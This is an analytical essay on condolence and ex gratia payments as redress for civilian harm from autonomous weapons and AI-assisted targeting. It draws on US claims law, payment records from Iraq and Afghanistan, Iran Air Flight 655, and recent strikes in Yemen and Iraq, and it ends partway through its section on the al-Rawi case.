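# Condolence payments without admission of fault as a model for redress after autonomous weapon harms

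## What condolence payments are and which accountability gap they might fill

A condolence payment is money that armed forces give, as an expression of sympathy, to a civilian they have injured or to the family of a civilian they have killed. Armed forces also make such payments for lost property. Condolence payments are a kind of ex gratia payment, which means that the payer has no legal duty to pay and does not admit fault. The United States has made payments like these in every significant military operation since the Korean War, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They are relevant to autonomous weapons because such a weapon could kill civilians in circumstances where no court would convict anyone and the families had no other source of money.

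In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Crootof (2016) describes a hypothetical weapon armed with torpedoes that patrols a preset stretch of sea and attacks anything it identifies as an enemy warship. It sinks a cruise ship, killing everyone on board, though nobody intended the sinking or acted recklessly. This case is harder to prosecute than one in which someone programmed the weapon to commit a war crime, or recklessly sent a weapon that cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets into a city. Crootof expects such an accident sooner or later if states keep fielding these weapons, because large programs contain errors, testers cannot anticipate every situation, and enemies will try to deceive the system.

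### Where existing law stops

An individual is criminally liable for a war crime, a serious violation of international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in armed conflict), normally only if they acted wilfully. Tribunals usually take that to mean with intent or recklessness, where recklessness is seeing that a result is possible and accepting it. Ordinary negligence, the failure to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen, is not enough. An officer who launched the torpedo weapon in good faith has therefore not committed a war crime under this definition, and neither have the programmers or the manufacturer.

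The special rule for commanders does not help much. A superior answers for a subordinate's crimes if she had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. But the rule applies only if the subordinate committed a crime, and a machine without intentions cannot commit one. A commander cannot punish a machine, and she may be unable to stop an attack that unfolds faster than a human can react. It is also unclear whether one bad attack by one unit would count as a warning about every unit running the same software.

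Legislators could narrow this part of the gap by making negligence sufficient for a war crime, as Azerbaijan and the Netherlands do in domestic law. Crootof opposes this, arguing that lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, that prosecutors would choose cases for political reasons or bring none, and that it is unjust to punish a person for a machine's unpredictable actions. The last argument is persuasive for the cruise ship as Crootof describes it, but weaker against a negligence rule in general, because negligence concerns risks that somebody should have foreseen.

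Under the rule of state responsibility, a state must make reparation for its breaches of international law even if no individual is guilty. Reparation can mean restoring what the state damaged, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", which includes acknowledging the breach and apologising. Crootof would attribute the weapon's actions to the state that fielded it, whether one compares the weapon to a missile or to a soldier. On paper, then, that state owes reparation for the cruise ship.

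But state responsibility requires a breach, and Crootof's argument assumes that the sinking is a serious violation of humanitarian law. The state could reply that the sinking was an accident and that it took every precaution the law demands. If that reply succeeded, the state would owe nothing. The families would also have trouble bringing the claim themselves. State responsibility developed as law between states, and the International Court of Justice and the regional human rights courts face legal and political limits in applying it. The International Criminal Court can order reparations for individual victims, but only against a person it has convicted, and in the hard case there is no such person.

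Humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, so an attack that kills civilians can be legal if the expected harm is not excessive. Suppose the torpedo weapon correctly sinks a warship and the explosion kills the crew of a fishing boat nearby. If the attack met that test, neither the state nor any individual owes the crew's families anything under international law. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, a later article with the same title, describes this as an accountability gap built into the law of armed conflict, and proposes making states pay for both lawful and unlawful harm. Wexler and Robbennolt, in *Designing Amends for Lawful Civilian Casualties*, likewise find that the law offers little redress for harm it has authorised.

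Only the criminal part of this gap has much to do with autonomy. If an ordinary bomb destroys a family's house in a lawful attack, the family is in the same position as the fishing crew's family and has the same difficulty suing a state. Autonomous weapons add a class of cases that look like atrocities but have no culprit. Armed forces developed condolence payments for harm that people caused, and much of that experience should carry over because the rest of the gap exists with or without autonomy.

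### Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Crootof's definition is similar, and close to the one in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on these weapons. She distinguishes them from landmines and tripwire guns, which react to a preset trigger without processing information about their surroundings. Some autonomous weapons already existed when Crootof wrote. The Israeli Harpy, for instance, flies over an area and attacks radar emitters that match its programming, and the person who launches it does not know which radars it will hit. Most such systems operate under human supervision, so the same weapon can act autonomously in one engagement and under close control in another.

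In AI-assisted targeting, software finds or ranks possible targets, and an officer decides whether to approve the strike. The nearest category in Crootof's article is the semi-autonomous weapon, such as a drone whose human operator selects and engages the target.

The difference between AI-assisted and autonomous attacks affects blame because it changes what an investigator can examine. In an AI-assisted strike, an officer decides to attack a particular target, so an investigator can ask what the officer saw, what warnings the officer had, and whether the officer approved the strike despite an obvious risk to civilians. In an autonomous attack, the last human decision may have come hours earlier and concerned only a region and a type of target, so a prosecutor would have to show that deploying the weapon was itself reckless.

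Still, human approval does not guarantee that anyone is guilty. An officer who honestly relies on a wrong recommendation may be negligent at worst, and the law of war crimes then applies no more than it does to the torpedo weapon. Crootof makes the same point about proposals to keep every weapon under "meaningful human control". An operator can have good information, good training and a well-tested weapon, and civilians may still die. Investigators could then identify who was in control without being able to show that this person committed a crime.

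### Claims under the Foreign Claims Act

The Foreign Claims Act gives victims of US forces abroad one route to compensation that resembles an ordinary legal claim. Congress passed the Act in 1942, and it is now section 2734 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It lets the military departments appoint commissions to pay for death, injury and property damage outside the United States. Its stated aim is to maintain friendly relations. Foreign governments and inhabitants of foreign countries can claim, with inhabitants defined by residence rather than citizenship. Insurers cannot use the Act to recover what they have paid to a victim. Nationals of a country at war with the United States, or of that country's ally, can be paid only if the commission or the local commander finds them "friendly".

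Under the Army's rule, *Claims payable under the Foreign Claims Act* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the harm must result from either noncombat activity of the armed forces or a negligent or wrongful act by a soldier or civilian employee. The wording does not require negligence for noncombat activity. For a negligent or wrongful act, it usually makes no difference whether the soldier was on duty. Fault can still matter under local law, however. Under the Air Force's version, *Foreign Claims*, also in the Code, officials must follow the law, customs and standards of the country where the claim arose, except on causation and a few other points. Both services refuse claims based solely on compassionate grounds.

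A claimant has two years to file. The Air Force counts from when the claimant discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, the act that caused the loss, and war does not pause the two-year period. Awards are usually capped at $100,000. If a claim is worth more, the head of the department may pay the first $100,000 and refer the rest to the Treasury. Anyone who accepts an award within the cap must take it as full settlement of the claim.

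People who work for the armed forces decide claims under the Foreign Claims Act. Under the Army's rules (Code of Federal Regulations, beginning with *Statutory authority for the Foreign Claims Act*), a commission normally has one or three members, and at least two members of a three-person commission must be military lawyers or claims attorneys. A lawyer sitting alone can ordinarily award up to $15,000 and a three-person commission up to $50,000. Larger awards need approval from higher up. Except in small claims, a commission should give the claimant its reasons at least 30 days before it refuses a claim, so that the claimant can ask it to reconsider. After that, its decision is legally final. Air Force commissions, by contrast, do not mention reconsideration in their denial letters.

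A victim can file a claim and, if the Army rejects it, can usually expect to learn why. But the victim has no right to the money. The statute provides that commissions "may" pay, and officials can reject a claim if they decide payment is not in the best interest of the United States.

The Act does not cover most harm from weapons anyway. The combat exclusion bars any claim that arises from enemy action or results "directly or indirectly from an act of the armed forces" in combat. The U.S. Code makes an exception for an accident or malfunction of a US aircraft, including its airborne ordnance, if the accident is only indirectly related to combat and happens while the aircraft is preparing for, going to or returning from a combat mission. This distinction is odd when applied to autonomous weapons, because villagers can claim if an armed drone malfunctions on its way home and crashes into their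 village, but probably cannot if it malfunctions during its mission and selects the village as a target.

The cruise ship families would probably fail too. A torpedo fired by a sea patrol weapon is not an aircraft's ordnance, and an attack on a supposed enemy warship looks like an act in combat even when the target is wrong. A lawyer could argue that a machine's error at sea, with no battle going on, is not combat, and section 2734 does not define the word. A commission might agree. Crootof, citing the legal historian John Fabian Witt, observes that claims officials often find ways around the exclusions in the Act. But they would be doing so out of goodwill, and the families could not insist on it.

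### Solatia and condolence payments

Solatia are small payments of sympathy that armed forces make where such payments are customary. The Army's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Solatia payment*, names Micronesia, Japan, Korea and Thailand as places with this custom. Elsewhere, a claims commission should ask its command claims service or the head of the Army's claims service for guidance. Payment requires a local custom and a victim, but the rule does not require a finding of negligence. The local command pays from its operating funds, not from the money set aside for claims. Victims have no legal entitlement to solatia, but the Army does not deduct solatia from awards under the Foreign Claims Act, as it does damages paid by the responsible soldier.

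Condolence payments cover harm that the combat exclusion leaves uncompensated. In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders drew them from the Commander's Emergency Response Program, a fund for urgent relief and small reconstruction projects. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *United States Department of Defence Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments* describes them as payments for death, injury and damage from US military operations that the Foreign Claims Act did not cover. Many writers use "solatia" and "condolence payment" interchangeably, and recipients might not notice a difference, but solatia legally depend on custom, while condolence payments depend on military operations.

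Congress created a new legal basis for condolence payments in December 2019, in section 1213 of that year's defence authorisation act. The Department of Defense's *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians* allow payments when property damage, injury or death is "incident to the use of force" by US forces, by a coalition that includes the United States, or by a military organisation supporting it. This condition does not depend on who selected the target or whether anyone made a mistake, so an attack by an autonomous weapon in US service would meet it just as an attack by a rifleman would.

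Military commanders decide whether to pay. Just Security's *DOD's New Ex Gratia Policy* reports that the June 2020 rules gave them standard payment levels and a procedure for documenting each case. Victims have no right to a payment, and commanders admit no legal wrongdoing by offering one. Section 1213 as enacted allowed at most $3 million a year through 2022, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2023). If a thousand people died on the cruise ship, the full annual allowance would provide $3,000 for each death.

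The same section requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every quarter on the payments it has made, or to explain why it made none, according to Just Security's *Congress Expands Oversight of U.S. Payments for Civilian Deaths*. This is a form of accountability to legislators for what happened, but the family may learn nothing from the reports.

How much a payment means seems to depend on what comes with it. Wexler and Robbennolt describe a US drone strike in Pakistan in January 2015 that accidentally killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama compensated the families, apologised in public, took full responsibility and ordered a review. In contrast, local families in Iraq and Afghanistan often received a small sum, but the United States tended not to acknowledge directly that it had caused the death or promise to try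 to prevent another.

Redress is what the victim receives, and accountability means that a person or a state has to answer for the harm. The families from the cruise ship could get redress without accountability, or get so little that it hardly counts as redress. The payments that US commanders made in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the responses to attacks in which automated systems or AI played a part, are the nearest available evidence on whether a payment that needs no finding of fault provides redress, accountability, both or neither.

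## Iraq and Afghanistan: who was paid, how much, and what critics objected to

US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan made thousands of payments to civilians, which left a record of how payment without admission of fault works in practice. Much of the official record comes from *Military Operations* (2007), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO interviewed commanders, military lawyers and finance officers from units that served there in 2005 and 2006.

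### From the incident to the payment

In Iraq, soldiers sometimes gave the victim or a relative a claims card. Otherwise the family had to report the incident to the military. A military lawyer or purchasing officer examined the evidence, checked the place and circumstances against the military's log of significant incidents, and assessed whether the Foreign Claims Act allowed payment. If the Act's combat exclusion ruled that out, the officer considered a condolence payment instead. The officer weighed the severity of the harm, asked trusted Iraqi attorneys and interpreters about local prices, and recommended a sum to the commander.

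If the commander approved, the family usually collected the money at a military office for civilian affairs or received it during a visit. Less often, units paid on the spot with the commander's spoken approval and did the paperwork later. The procedure in Afghanistan was similar, except that officers normally took the money to the family and had to deliver solatia within 48 hours of the incident. Commanders in both countries could refuse to pay.

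The military rejected some valid claims because its records did not confirm them. *The costs of war* (Gregory, 2019), which draws on press reports, earlier studies and interviews with officers, describes how soldiers failed to log some engagements and entered others with the wrong date or coordinates. Lawyers then dismissed credible eyewitnesses because nothing in the database matched their accounts. In Afghanistan, people in remote areas often could not reach the places where the military handed out cash, according to The Intercept (2015). An autonomous weapon that recorded each of its attacks might make incidents easier to confirm, but only if the armed force let the claims officer see the record.

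The combat exclusion also produced some strange results. In one case Gregory recounts, a US helicopter crew mistook an Iraqi fishing on the Tigris for an insurgent and killed him. Officials rejected his family's claim for his death as combat-related, but paid them $3,500 for his boat, which had drifted away and sunk after soldiers failed to secure it. The crew's mistake resembles the torpedo weapon's mistake about the cruise ship, and the family lost its claim because the crew believed they were attacking an enemy.

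Officials could read the exclusion more generously. In May 2006, a US military truck lost its brakes and crashed in Kabul, and a riot followed. American bullets killed at least six young men in the crossfire. Witt (2008) reports in *Form and Substance in the Law of Counterinsurgency Damages* that their families received damages under the Foreign Claims Act.

### Ceilings, totals and a worked example

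According to GAO, condolence payments began in March 2004 in Iraq and in November 2005 in Afghanistan. Witt gives earlier dates for both, but even by his dates, payments in Afghanistan began three years after the war did. Gregory writes that officials had at first judged such payments culturally inappropriate there.

GAO lists these upper limits for each death, injury or loss of property:

| Type of payment | Death | Serious injury | Property damage |
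| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condolence, Iraq, September 2004 | $2,500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Condolence, Iraq, from November 2004 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Condolence, Iraq, from April 2006, in extraordinary circumstances | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Solatia, Afghanistan, from October 2005 | about $2,336 | about $467 | about $236 |

GAO gives the example of a family that loses two members when US forces hit their car. The family could ordinarily receive at most $7,500, made up of $2,500 for each death and $2,500 for the car. Under the September 2004 limits, the maximum would have been $5,500. From April 2006, a division's commanding general could have approved up to $30,000 for the family by treating the case as extraordinary.

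If a soldier on a routine errand had instead killed the same two people by careless driving, the family could have sought up to $100,000 on a single claim under the Foreign Claims Act, more than thirteen times the $7,500. Car accidents were among the main reasons for paying claims under the Act in Iraq.

But the ceilings exaggerate the difference in what people received. In the claims files Witt examined, the average award for a death under the Act was just over $4,200, so two deaths would have brought about $8,400, not counting the car. Across all kinds of claim, including minor property damage, the Pentagon paid about $26 million on roughly 21,450 claims from the two countries between fiscal years 2003 and 2006, or about $1,200 each. A typical family whose case fell under the combat exclusion lost some money, the small chance of a large award, and a procedure in which officials were supposed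 to apply legal standards and give reasons.

Over the same four years the Pentagon reported more than $29 million in condolence payments and about $1.9 million in solatia. Most of this money went to Iraq, where condolence spending fell from $21.5 million in 2005 to $7.3 million in 2006. In Afghanistan the two kinds of payment together totalled about $352,000 in 2006. Officers suggested several reasons for the fall in Iraq, such as changes in the number of offensives and the growing role of Iraqi forces, but the Pentagon had not analysed the decline.

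These totals are a poor guide to how many civilians US forces harmed. The Pentagon did not record how many people asked for condolence money or how many it refused, some families never reported an incident, and some payments covered harm caused by coalition partners or insurgents. Commanders told GAO that they used other reports, not the payment records, when they adjusted their operations. Paying a family therefore did not by itself lead anyone to correct what had gone wrong. Under a similar scheme for autonomous weapons, a software fault could keep killing people while commanders paid for each death.

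### What the released files show

The best evidence on refusals comes from files that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained and released in 2007. Witt identifies about 490 claims in them, nearly all from 2005 and 2006. Officials denied 404, relying on the combat exclusion in 233. Army lawyers appear to have granted condolence payments in only 70 of those 233 cases, and the other 163 families seem to have received nothing. Because the ACLU had asked for records about civilian deaths, the files are not a fair sample of all claims, and the refusal rate may have been lower among other claims.

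Witt found that officials treated similar incidents differently, with no apparent pattern. Some treated a checkpoint shooting as combat and refused to consider the claim, while others asked whether the soldier had been negligent. A stray warning shot could count as evidence of a soldier's fault in one file and as combat in another. In at least one case, officials presumed that any shot by a US soldier was combat. They rejected another claim despite witness statements, photographs and a police report. Sometimes they gave no reason for refusing a claim.

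This matters for autonomous weapons because claims officers would have to decide whether a machine's mistake was combat or an accident. Officers could not agree on whether a warning shot counted as combat, so they are unlikely to agree on how to classify a software error.

Condolence payment amounts varied just as widely. Just Security's *Condolence Payments FY 2015* (2018), a released Pentagon ledger, lists three payments of $1,000 each for deaths in the Afghan province of Logar and a $5,000 payment for an injury in Parwan. ProPublica's *Money as an Apology* describes a commander who paid one relative $40,000, or $5,000 for each person killed or wounded. Gregory cites a review of 1,630 Afghan payments in which the payment for the death of a son in 2012 was $5,000 in Uruzgan, $2,451.29 in Nangarhar and $238.41 in Kandahar.

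Limited funds explain some of the variation. Battalion commanders in Afghanistan often had no more than $25,000 at a time to cover both relief projects and condolence payments. Jonathan Tracy, a former army lawyer who handled claims in Baghdad, told Gregory that he would have paid every family $2,500 if he had had the money. Instead, he gave more to a widow with three children than to a widower who could still work. This was a humane way to divide too little money, but it also helps to explain why families often received less for the death of a woman than for the death of a man. A family told only the amount could easily take it as the value placed on the person's life.

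### CIVIC's case for better amends

The Campaign for Innocent Victims in Conflict (CIVIC), now the Center for Civilians in Conflict, criticised the payments while asking armed forces to make more of them. For its report on Afghanistan, *Losing the People* (Gaston and Wright, 2009), CIVIC interviewed 143 victims of the conflict. The vast majority had received nothing from international forces, and those who did get help often found it too little and too late. Gaston and Wright blamed a lack of coordination between the national contingents and the unreasonable expectation that a bereaved family would find the right troops and file a proper claim with them.

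The interviews also suggest that it matters who pays. The Afghan president's office gave about $2,000 to families who had lost someone, and in 2007 it distributed about $5 million, far more than the reported ex gratia payments of all the international forces combined. Yet Gaston and Wright concluded that this money largely failed as redress, because families did not see it as coming from those who had caused the harm. For people who blamed foreign troops, nothing replaced a direct apology and a gesture of condolence from those troops. A general fund for victims of autonomous weapons could have the same problem.

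Gaston and Wright wanted the international forces to agree on a common approach, set money aside for it, seek out victims and refer each case to the troops responsible. They also asked commanders to admit responsibility quickly and publicly where the facts warranted it, though not necessarily legal fault. Payments could then remain ex gratia without the silence that often came with them. CIVIC's *Afghanistan* (2011), a press release about two civilians killed the day before, repeated the call for a standing policy covering all future victims. Human Rights Watch suggested a more independent arrangement, with a single system that the United Nations mission might run and the Afghan human rights commission might monitor.

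The Pentagon was slow to adopt common rules. In August 2010 the Secretary of Defense sent Congress the Department of Defense's *FY2010 NDAA Section 1230 Report* (2010), on whether uniform procedures were feasible and desirable, but the department did not issue interim regulations until 2020. Witt's account of the Foreign Claims Act suggests one reason this was hard. Fixed rules would have made decisions more consistent, but commanders would have lost the freedom to spend money where they thought it would help the war effort.

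### Gregory's objection and the case for paying

Gregory, a political scientist, doubts that better administration would solve the main problem. He argues that commanders in both wars came to see civilian deaths as a strategic danger, because each death could turn people towards the insurgents, and used condolence payments to contain the anger. Military guides called money a "weapons system", and one lieutenant colonel described the payments as "a cheap yet effective method" of drawing support away from insurgents. Gregory thinks an army that pays for this reason treats victims as a means to an end, and so devalues their lives even while compensating them.

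He also thinks the sums had this effect. One US voucher from Baghdad listed "death of wife" under supplies and services, with a quantity of one and a unit price of $2,500. American soldiers automatically had life insurance worth $400,000. An Iraqi who had lost four relatives in an airstrike and needed major hip surgery refused $15,000, calling it "an insult".

Payments that an army makes to win a village's support can still be worth making, because a widow can use the money to pay for an operation. Amanda Carroll and Marcus Schulzke, whose work Gregory discusses, argue that armed forces have a duty to compensate civilians even for lawful harm, and that cash is useful because people can use it to replace whatever they have lost, from wages to livestock. But they consider the actual programme woefully inadequate. Sarah Holewinski, CIVIC's director during the Afghan war, welcomed the fact that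 the payments were both compassionate and in the military's own interest.

Gregory replies that commanders may not keep paying for long. If they pay because civilians matter to the campaign, they will stop when civilians no longer matter to it. He notes that US forces made only three condolence payments in Iraq between 2014 and 2017, though part of the drop may be because fewer troops were on the ground to meet families. In 2019 the Pentagon made 611 payments worth $1,644,116, all but six of them in Afghanistan (Defense One, 2020).

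Two attacks near the Afghan city of Kunduz show how much payment depended on discretion. In October 2015 the crew of a US gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital for a Taliban building and killed 42 people. President Obama apologised, the military disciplined sixteen people, and families received $6,000 for each death. At Boz, a US investigation found that American and Afghan forces had killed 33 civilians while returning fire at Taliban fighters in houses. The United States paid nothing and left the matter to the Afghan government, according to The Express Tribune. The legal circumstances differed, but the rules for condolence payments did not depend on fault, and an Afghan villager would find it hard to see why only the hospital's victims deserved payment.

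### Whether the payments reduced violence

Researchers can test the factual claim behind the military argument for condolence payments. Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?*, studied violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 and found that insurgent attacks tended to increase after coalition forces killed civilians. If payments weaken this reaction, they protect both soldiers and the civilians who would have died in the later attacks.

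Daniel Silverman's *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020) is the most direct test of whether condolence payments were linked to lower violence. Silverman combined data on 4,046 payments that coalition forces made in Iraq between 2004 and 2008 with local data on civilian harm and insurgent violence. Payments were associated with lower local violence, whether victims received cash or help in kind. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, but not necessarily large.

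He thinks the best explanation is that payments gave civilians new information about the soldiers' intentions. One of Gaston and Wright's interviews fits this. A man in Kandahar whose relative was shot by Canadian troops in 2007 said that the assistance his family received months later showed "that they care" and that the killing was unintentional. The assistance came from a US aid programme rather than the Canadian army, so who paid mattered less to him than Gaston and Wright's general finding would suggest.

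Commanders chose whom to pay, which creates a problem in Silverman's data that is hard to correct. They may have paid more readily where relations were already improving and violence might have fallen anyway. *Restitution or Retribution*, a related study of payments to people whom US forces had wrongly detained in Iraq, tries to address this problem by using variation in payments that was plausibly unrelated to expected violence. It too links payment to fewer attacks, which makes Silverman's conclusion more believable, although losing a relative is different from being wrongly detained. Both studies concern a counterinsurgency in which soldiers needed local people's cooperation.

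Even if payments reduce violence, victims may not have received justice. Silverman measured attacks, which can fall because neighbours stop blaming the soldiers, even while the bereaved family is still in debt and has no explanation of what happened. Attack counts also would not record a man who refuses the money as an insult but never takes up arms. To learn whether families got justice, researchers would have to ask whether the money covered their losses, whether anyone explained and acknowledged what had happened, and whether people with similar losses were treated alike.

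If the policy aimed only at reducing violence, a commander would have little reason to pay the families of the cruise ship's passengers. They would probably live in many countries, far from the fighting, and have no influence over any insurgency.

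## Payment after automated or AI-assisted targeting: Iran Air Flight 655 and Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The real event most similar to the sinking of the cruise ship happened on 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the results to the crew. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, during a wave of strikes. A US official said the military had used software to look for threats for those strikes.

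The captain of the *Vincennes* chose to fire on Flight 655, and nobody has shown that software helped find the target of the strike that killed al-Rawi, so neither case is a proven autonomous killing. In both cases, though, US officials had to decide what to offer victims' families without any public finding that an American was to blame.

### What Aegis showed and what the crew decided

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history of the incident, explains how the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Aircraft transponders send out identifying codes. An operator picked up a military code, most likely from an F-14 still on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian code, but the officer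 coordinating air defence discounted it because Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both. A sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it, partly because it was 27 minutes late and partly because of a change of time zone.

The crew knew the airliner as track 4474, but Aegis had merged its data with that of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, and now listed the airliner as 4131. Aegis added to the confusion by giving the number 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Captain William Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, the crew answered that it was descending. This was true of the jet, but the airliner was climbing, as the ship's own radar showed. Rogers then fired two missiles at the airliner.

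The commander of the *Sides* had worked out that the aircraft was civilian because it was climbing steadily and emitted no fighter radar signals. He did not pass this on because he assumed Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data, and that identifying an aircraft's type still required human judgement. The investigators could not explain why the crew had reported a descent, but Crowe doubted that this error determined the decision by Captain Rogers, who had less than five minutes to make it. Crowe found no culpable conduct on board and held Iran mainly responsible. He also recommended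 changes to the displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to Cox, the inquiry recommended no disciplinary action, and officials at first hid from the public that the ship had entered Iranian waters against standing orders.

A prosecutor would have had trouble with the Flight 655 case even though a human fired the missiles, because the mistake came from an operator, a confusing display, a reassigned track number and a captain who trusted his team. Similar errors in data and design could affect an autonomous weapon.

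### The 1996 settlement

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in February 1996. Under the court's *Settlement Agreement on the Case Concerning the Aerial Incident*, the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. The Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal (1996), which deals with other disputes between the two countries, recorded the same amounts. According to The Spokesman-Review, US officials said the remaining $70 million settled banking claims unrelated to the airliner. Iran's state news agency reported that $30 million was compensation for the aircraft, but US officials denied this.

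The families of wage-earners were to receive $300,000 for each victim and other families $150,000. These figures fit the total exactly if 164 of the 248 victims were wage-earners and 84 were not, for an average of about $249,200 per victim. The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* gives an average of about $213,100 because it divides the money among all 290 dead.

In the agreement, the United States expressed "deep regret" without admitting liability, and both governments agreed that the settlement would not be a legal precedent. The agreement obliged the United States to pay, and in return Iran gave up its case and all related claims. The Black Vault calls the payment ex gratia, which is accurate in that the United States admitted no liability, but the payment was not simply a gift.

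The average payment was about a hundred times the ordinary $2,500 ceiling for a death in Iraq. Much of the difference is probably because Iran's government could keep a case going in an international court for years and had other claims to bargain with, while an Iraqi family had no such government behind it. If an autonomous weapon sank the cruise ship, the amount passengers' families received might therefore depend on whether their own governments took up the case. They might also wait a long time, as the Iranian families did for more than seven years. The money did not bring accountability either, and the Navy awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

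### Section 1213 and its regulations

Section 1213 of the defence act for 2020 is now the "sole authority" for ex gratia payments for harm from the use of force by US forces, so commanders can no longer pay families from the relief funds they used in Iraq and Afghanistan. Total payments are still capped at $3 million per calendar year, and Congress has extended the authority to the end of 2033, according to the U.S. Code.

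Congress has also changed the conditions. CIVIC's *Tracking Protection of Civilians Through the NDAA*, a guide to successive defence acts, records that the act for 2022 removed the requirement that recipients be "friendly to the United States". The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about pending and denied requests too.

The Department of Defense planned to replace its interim regulations of June 2020 by February 2022, yet commanders were still relying on them in August 2026. The regulations contain the "friendly" test that Congress has since removed from the statute.

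Under the regulations, the main purpose of a payment is to help commanders win and keep the support of local people. Authorised commanders can offer up to $5,000 for each person harmed. Certain senior commanders can approve up to $15,000, and larger payments need approval from the commander for the whole region or a designee. An offer should normally follow within 90 days. In deciding whether to offer a payment, the commander considers the severity of the harm, whether an American representative could meet the family safely, and whether the money would improve local relations. Officials must tell the family that the payment is not compensation.

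Two provisions of the regulations matter especially for wars between states, where armed forces might use autonomous weapons heavily. One states that payments may be rare in conventional combat, and the other forbids payments to residents of a place whose population "as a whole" is at war with the United States.

CIVIC (2020) welcomed the regulations because commanders finally had a common policy, and its director said that civilians should decide whether a payment was appropriate. A CIVIC staff member set out the organisation's concerns in Just Security, praising the standard amounts and the coverage of harm by coalition partners but objecting to treating condolence payments as a tool of counterinsurgency. The staff member also warned that the idea of a whole population at war undermines the distinction between civilians and fighters, on which humanitarian law depends. InterAction's *Making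 Amends for Civilian Harm* similarly criticises US policy for putting strategic interests ahead of victims' needs.

CIVIC's analysis also found a problem with the regulations' exclusion of people who took part in hostilities or accepted the risks of supporting military operations. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they mistake them for fighters, and the family can then lose its payment because of the same mistake. If an autonomous weapon wrongly classified a farmer as a fighter and the claims officer treated that classification as evidence, the error that led to the attack would also count against the claim. CIVIC wanted commanders to give people the benefit of the doubt when information was lacking.

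### Few payments, and none for three strikes in Yemen

From 2015 to 2019, the US military made 1,580 ex gratia payments worth just under $4.9 million, according to Lawfare, an average of about $3,100 each. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2024) lists a total of only two payments for 2023. The reports covering 2024 and 2025 give no yearly total and describe no completed payment.

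The end of the war in Afghanistan must account for much of the drop, since nearly all the earlier payments went to Afghans. It does not explain why the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, determined that ex gratia payments were "not appropriate" for three US airstrikes in Yemen in April 2025. The department's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, issued in August 2026, attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to the strikes, including 80 deaths and 171 injuries at the port of Ras Isa. The department gave no reason for any of the three decisions.

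The cost of paying these victims depends heavily on the rate:

| Rate | Cost for Yemen | Compared with the $3 million annual ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Iraq ceiling, $2,500 for each death or injury | $990,000 | One third |
| Lowest approval limit in the 2020 regulations, $5,000 for each death or injury | $1.98 million | Two thirds |
| Iraq ceiling in extraordinary cases, $10,000 for each death or injury | $3.96 million | 1.3 times |
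| Iran Air, lower rate, $150,000 for each death | $22.95 million | 7.7 times |
| Iran Air, average, about $249,200 for each death | $38.1 million | 12.7 times |
| Iran Air, higher rate, $300,000 for each death | $45.9 million | 15.3 times |

The Iran Air figures exclude the injured and are not adjusted for inflation since 1996. The report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured for the strike near Saada, but its text reverses the numbers. The first three rows would stay the same either way. If the text is right, the average Iran Air rate would give about $32.9 million.

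Lack of money therefore did not prevent modest payments. The department could have given $5,000 for every person killed or injured and still had a third of the year's allowance left. But at the Iran Air rates, even a willing commander would soon have run out of money, and paying the families would have required a separate settlement or more money from Congress.

The department may have had practical reasons for refusing. It did not interview witnesses or visit the sites because the areas were contested, and delivering cash there could have been dangerous. The regulations also forbid payments if there is an undue risk that a hostile group will seize the money. But these are reasons to delay payment or find a safer way to make it, and they would not prevent an apology. Without an explanation, families cannot tell whether the department thought payment unsafe, unhelpful to its campaign or undeserved.

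### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which oversees operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." Computer vision is software that recognises objects in images. Central Command's software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding targets with machine learning.

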